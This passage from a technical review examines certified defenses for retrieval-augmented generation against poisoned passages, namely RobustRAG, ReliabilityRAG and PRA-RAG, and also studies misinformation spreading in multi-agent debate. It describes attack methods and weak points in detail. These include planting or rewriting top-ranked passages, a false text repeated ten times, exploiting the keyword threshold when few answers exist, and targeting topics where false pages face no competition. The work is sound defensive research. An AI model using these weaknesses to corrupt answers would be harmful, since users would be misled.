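Suppose ten passages produce eight votes for Everest, one for Fuji and one "I don't know", so Everest leads by 7. An attacker who replaces a passage can move one vote from Everest to Fuji, which cuts the lead by two. After three such replacements Everest still wins 5 to 4, but after four it loses 5 to 4. In general, an answer survives any r replacements if its lead is greater than 2r.

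RobustRAG's main certificate covers a weaker attacker, who can add passages but not alter existing ones. In a list of ten, r new passages push out the r lowest-ranked ones. The certificate therefore considers only the 10 − r passages that are sure to stay, and requires

a − b > r,

where a is the number of those passages that vote for the leading answer and b is the number that vote for the runner-up. If three new passages push out three Everest votes, the other seven passages still favor Everest by 5 to 1, and the lead of 4 exceeds 3. If four push out four Everest votes, the lead is only 3 and the guarantee fails. But if the four lowest-ranked passages include the Fuji vote and the "I don't know", 6 to 0 remains, and Everest survives four as well.

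For short answers, the next-word version needs a similar margin at every step, with the top word's total exceeding the second's by more than r. The keyword version sorts keywords into those that will always pass the threshold, those that the attacker can never get past it, and those that may or may not pass. It then runs the model on every combination of the uncertain keywords and certifies the question only if every response is correct. If there are more than 15 uncertain keywords, there are too many combinations to run, and the question counts as unprotected.

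The keyword version is vulnerable when few passages yield an answer. Its default threshold for short answers is a fifth of the number of answers, capped at three. With five answers or fewer, the threshold is at most one, so any word from a single false passage meets it. The published certification steps don't check for this case, so the certified figures for keywords may be too high unless the software does.

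### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search and tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset. On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about the news, certified accuracy with one injected passage was 69 to 71 percent for multiple-choice questions and 31 to 38 percent when the models had to write out their answers. On Natural Questions (NQ), it was 26 to 36 percent. These figures are for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small, long outdated models. GPT-3.5 gave similar results.

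Certified accuracy falls as the number of corrupted passages rises. On the multiple-choice questions, it was above 50 percent with three of the ten passages corrupted. With five corrupted, it is zero because the authentic passages no longer outnumber the false ones.

An attacker who can rewrite existing passages, such as by editing a Wikipedia page that already tops the results, does more harm because the lost passages may be the best ones instead of the lowest-ranked. With one rewritten passage, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71 to 59 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 26 to 20 percent on NQ with keywords.

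Xiang and colleagues also attacked the system with a planted passage that repeated its false text ten times. For Llama-2, the results of that test were far from the certified figures.

| Questions and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with one planted passage | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, plain RAG | 61% | 9% | none |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, next-word | 61% | 60% | 31% |
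| NQ, plain RAG | 57% | 33% | none |
| NQ, keywords | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| NQ, next-word | 53% | 51% | 36% |

With keywords, Llama-2 answered 64 percent of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, but the proof covers only 34 percent. The attack failed on the other 30 percent, but a different one might succeed. Accuracy against the worst possible passage therefore lies between the two figures. A certificate is a lower bound on what the method can withstand, so a method certified against three corrupted passages may still answer correctly with four.

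Part of the gap comes from the proof itself, which does not certify questions with too many in-between keywords. The certificate for a plain majority vote is tighter, because an attacker who controls r votes can force a tie or a win whenever the lead is r or less.

On clean evidence, RobustRAG lowered Llama-2's accuracy by at most 4 points in the table. GPT-3.5 lost more, falling from 65.4 to 56.4 percent on RealtimeQA. Mistral lost 7 points on the same questions with the next-word version. Giving the model three passages at a time removed that loss but lowered certified accuracy, because one false passage then corrupts the answer from its whole group. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG.

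### Removing passages that contradict the majority

Reducing passages to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks any contradictions. The method then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives those passages to the main model in full. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

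With a perfect contradiction detector, this method tolerates any number of corrupted passages below half the total. The authentic passages all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half the passages. A corrupted passage contradicts every authentic one, so any consistent set that includes one contains only corrupted passages and is smaller. The proof assumes that authentic passages never appear to disagree, but in practice they sometimes do.

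Another theorem allows the detector to make mistakes if at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted. The chance that a corrupted passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks toward zero as the number of passages grows. But the detector's false alarm rate on pairs of authentic answers must stay below μ/m, where m is the number of authentic passages and μ is a constant below one half. With 15 passages, three of them corrupted, and μ = 1/4, that allows false alarms on only about 2 percent of authentic pairs. This limit tightens as authentic passages are added, while a given detector's error rate stays roughly the same, so any detector that raises false alarms eventually fails to meet the condition. The proof also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, although planted passages with similar wording would probably cause similar errors.

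Simulations give a better idea of what to expect from lists of realistic length. Shen and colleagues assumed false alarms on 5 percent of authentic pairs and missed contradictions on 20 or 40 percent of mixed pairs. Corrupted passages almost never entered the largest set until more than about three passages in ten, or seven in twenty, were corrupted.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, one of ten passages made a false claim:

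| Method | RealtimeQA, clean | False passage ranked first | Ranked last | NQ, clean | False passage ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 66.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ReliabilityRAG was the most accurate under attack in all four cases and lost at most one point of accuracy on clean evidence. On NQ, RobustRAG was no more accurate under attack than plain RAG, because it had already lost about as much accuracy on clean evidence as plain RAG lost to the false passage.

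For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two passages each, gets an answer from each sample and looks for contradictions among the answers. It draws higher-ranked passages more often, with each rank carrying 90 percent of the weight of the one above. In a list of 50, the top passage has about 10 percent of the total weight and the bottom 25 together have less than 7 percent. The proved guarantee depends on the total weight of the corrupted passages, so it is stronger against 25 corrupted passages at the bottom than against one at the top.

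If only the top passage is corrupted, the probability that at least half of the samples are clean is at least 97.9 percent. If the top two are corrupted, the same formula guarantees only about 62 percent. Favoring higher-ranked passages makes sense when attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results. The method is weakest when the false article ranks first, which is where Shah and Ozgur put theirs.

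### A majority among vectors

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority among vectors instead of answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and converts each group into a vector. It chooses the group whose vector is the center of the smallest sphere containing more than half of the 56 vectors. It then averages the vectors of the three passages in that group, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and the model answers from the result.

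The proof limits how far corrupted passages can turn the chosen group's vector. It doesn't establish that the answer stays correct, and the limits are loose. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, the limits averaged between 0.93 and 1.91 radians (about 53 to 109 degrees), depending on the model and dataset. Vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so the larger limits would allow the attacker to replace the meaning completely.

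The proof also requires more than half of the groups to be free of corrupted passages. One corrupted passage in eight leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. PRA-RAG therefore tolerates one corrupted passage in eight, while a simple vote could tolerate up to three, because each false passage contaminates every group that contains it. Tan and colleagues describe their main test as 20 percent poisoning, but they round down, so it has one corrupted passage in eight.

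Besides a clean majority, the guarantee requires the groups with corrupted passages to lie apart from the clean ones. The main text says that the method doesn't rely on such strict separation, but the appendix assumes it to show that the method chooses a clean group. A planted passage that copies an authentic one and changes only a date could have nearly the same vector, which would violate that assumption.

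The measured results were better than the proof alone would suggest. Under attack, with Vicuna-7B on the MS-MARCO dataset, PRA-RAG was 68 percent accurate and adopted the planted answer 1 percent of the time, while plain RAG was 35 percent accurate and adopted it 33 percent of the time. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate than PRA-RAG on all three datasets but adopted the planted answer more often.

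PRA-RAG also kept working in tests where its proof no longer applied. When four of 20 passages were corrupted, only 49 percent of groups of three and 28 percent of groups of five were clean, yet Tan and colleagues found adoption rates of 3 percent or less. PoisonedRAG's texts were apparently easy to tell apart from authentic ones, and an attack designed against PRA-RAG might succeed more often. *RAGSentinel*, another method from 2026, is also designed to find a certifiable geometric consensus.

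### The limit on corruption and the authentic majority

The limit in these proofs applies to corrupted passages that reach the prompt, not to those in the collection. A few planted texts can fill nearly the whole prompt, as PoisonedRAG's did, and no majority method can recover the right answer from such a prompt. An earlier stage of the system therefore has to keep most planted text out, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) places its defenses at the retrieval stage.

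Xiang and colleagues argue that a web search engine does much to keep corrupted passages within the limit, since an attacker would struggle to capture most of the top results. This is plausible for a popular question, but much less so for one about an invented fitness tracker or a newly fabricated quotation, where the false pages may be the only ones on the subject. A system also cannot know how many of its ten passages are corrupted, so the limit remains an assumption about the attacker.

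Even without an attacker, most retrieved passages may not support the right answer. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 26 percent of passages contained it word for word on RealtimeQA, 31 percent on NQ and 19 percent on another dataset, TriviaQA. Some of the rest may have given the answer in other words, but a ten-passage list might still hold only two or three passages that support it, which helps to explain why certified accuracy on NQ is so low. Retrieving more passages raised certified accuracy in RobustRAG's tests, but gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages added less relevant information.

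When Shen and colleagues tested several corrupted passages at once, they first replaced the passages that lacked the answer with rewordings of ones that had it. This made the test match the theorem, but it also gave the system many more uncorrupted passages containing the answer than its searches had found. Those tests used embedded instructions, so they don't show how well the method works against several false claims.

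A vote also counts passages whether or not their sources are independent. If seven legitimate pages copy the same outdated figure, that figure wins, and its lead may be large enough for the certificate to guarantee that three replacements can't change the wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by comparing each answer with a known correct one, which a user with a new question doesn't have.

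### Answers that no single passage contains

Voting by passage works only if a single passage can answer the question, and no true record in the DRNOISE tasks can do so alone. In the supplier task, a model that sees only one of the true records should return "I don't know". A model that sees only the false review will return Orison, the wrong supplier, so Orison wins by one vote to none.

Isolating passages would therefore worsen performance on these tasks. GPT-5.4 solved most of them when everything was in one prompt, because it could combine the records and reject the false summary. RobustRAG would prevent both. In its experiments, ReliabilityRAG also drops passages that produce "I don't know" before looking for contradictions, which would leave only the false review as evidence. Larger groups would help only if the right records happened to fall into the same group.

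Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting each one into parts that a single passage can answer. In the supplier task, a system could ask which company a code stands for, then when that company's certification expires, and hold a vote on each part. But each part would need its own majority. If only the vendor directory links the code to a name, one false entry there is enough to tie the vote.

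A system could also vote by line of evidence instead of by passage. Each DRNOISE task has two complete routes to the answer, so a system that assembled both could outvote the false summary two to one. But GPT-5.4 seldom retrieved even one complete route when the false summary was present.

### Voters that talk to each other

The guarantees also depend on the voters not reading each other's output. In a debate among AI agents, an agent that receives a false passage can influence the others through what it writes. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence with three copies of the same model, none of which was trying to deceive. The dose was the share of agents that received a false passage. The rest received no passage and relied on their training.

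The study tested three open models on commonsense questions, moral judgments and factual questions that take several steps. When all three agents in a debate had read the false passage, accuracy was 14 to 47 points lower than when none had. When only one had read it, the loss was 25 to 28 percent as large on the commonsense questions and 8 to 35 percent as large on the factual ones. These losses are probably larger than typical false text would cause, because the debates used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer.

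Becker and colleagues also had the models answer three times without discussion and took the majority answer, with as many copies reading the false passage as in the debate. With one misinformed copy, debate was never significantly better than this vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, since a misinformed copy that would have lost the vote could persuade another copy during the debate.

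When two or three copies had read the false passage, debate instead beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, although Llama-3.3 benefited less consistently than the other two models. A silent vote returns the majority's answer even when the majority is misinformed, while in a discussion some agents may change their minds. Keeping the voters apart is therefore most useful when the majority has not been misled, which is also the only case a voting certificate covers.

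Speaking order also mattered, much as timing did for research agents. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

When all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. The warning did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. Becker and colleagues tried adding a fourth agent that listed unsupported claims after the others had stated their answers and just before the vote, but this never raised accuracy.
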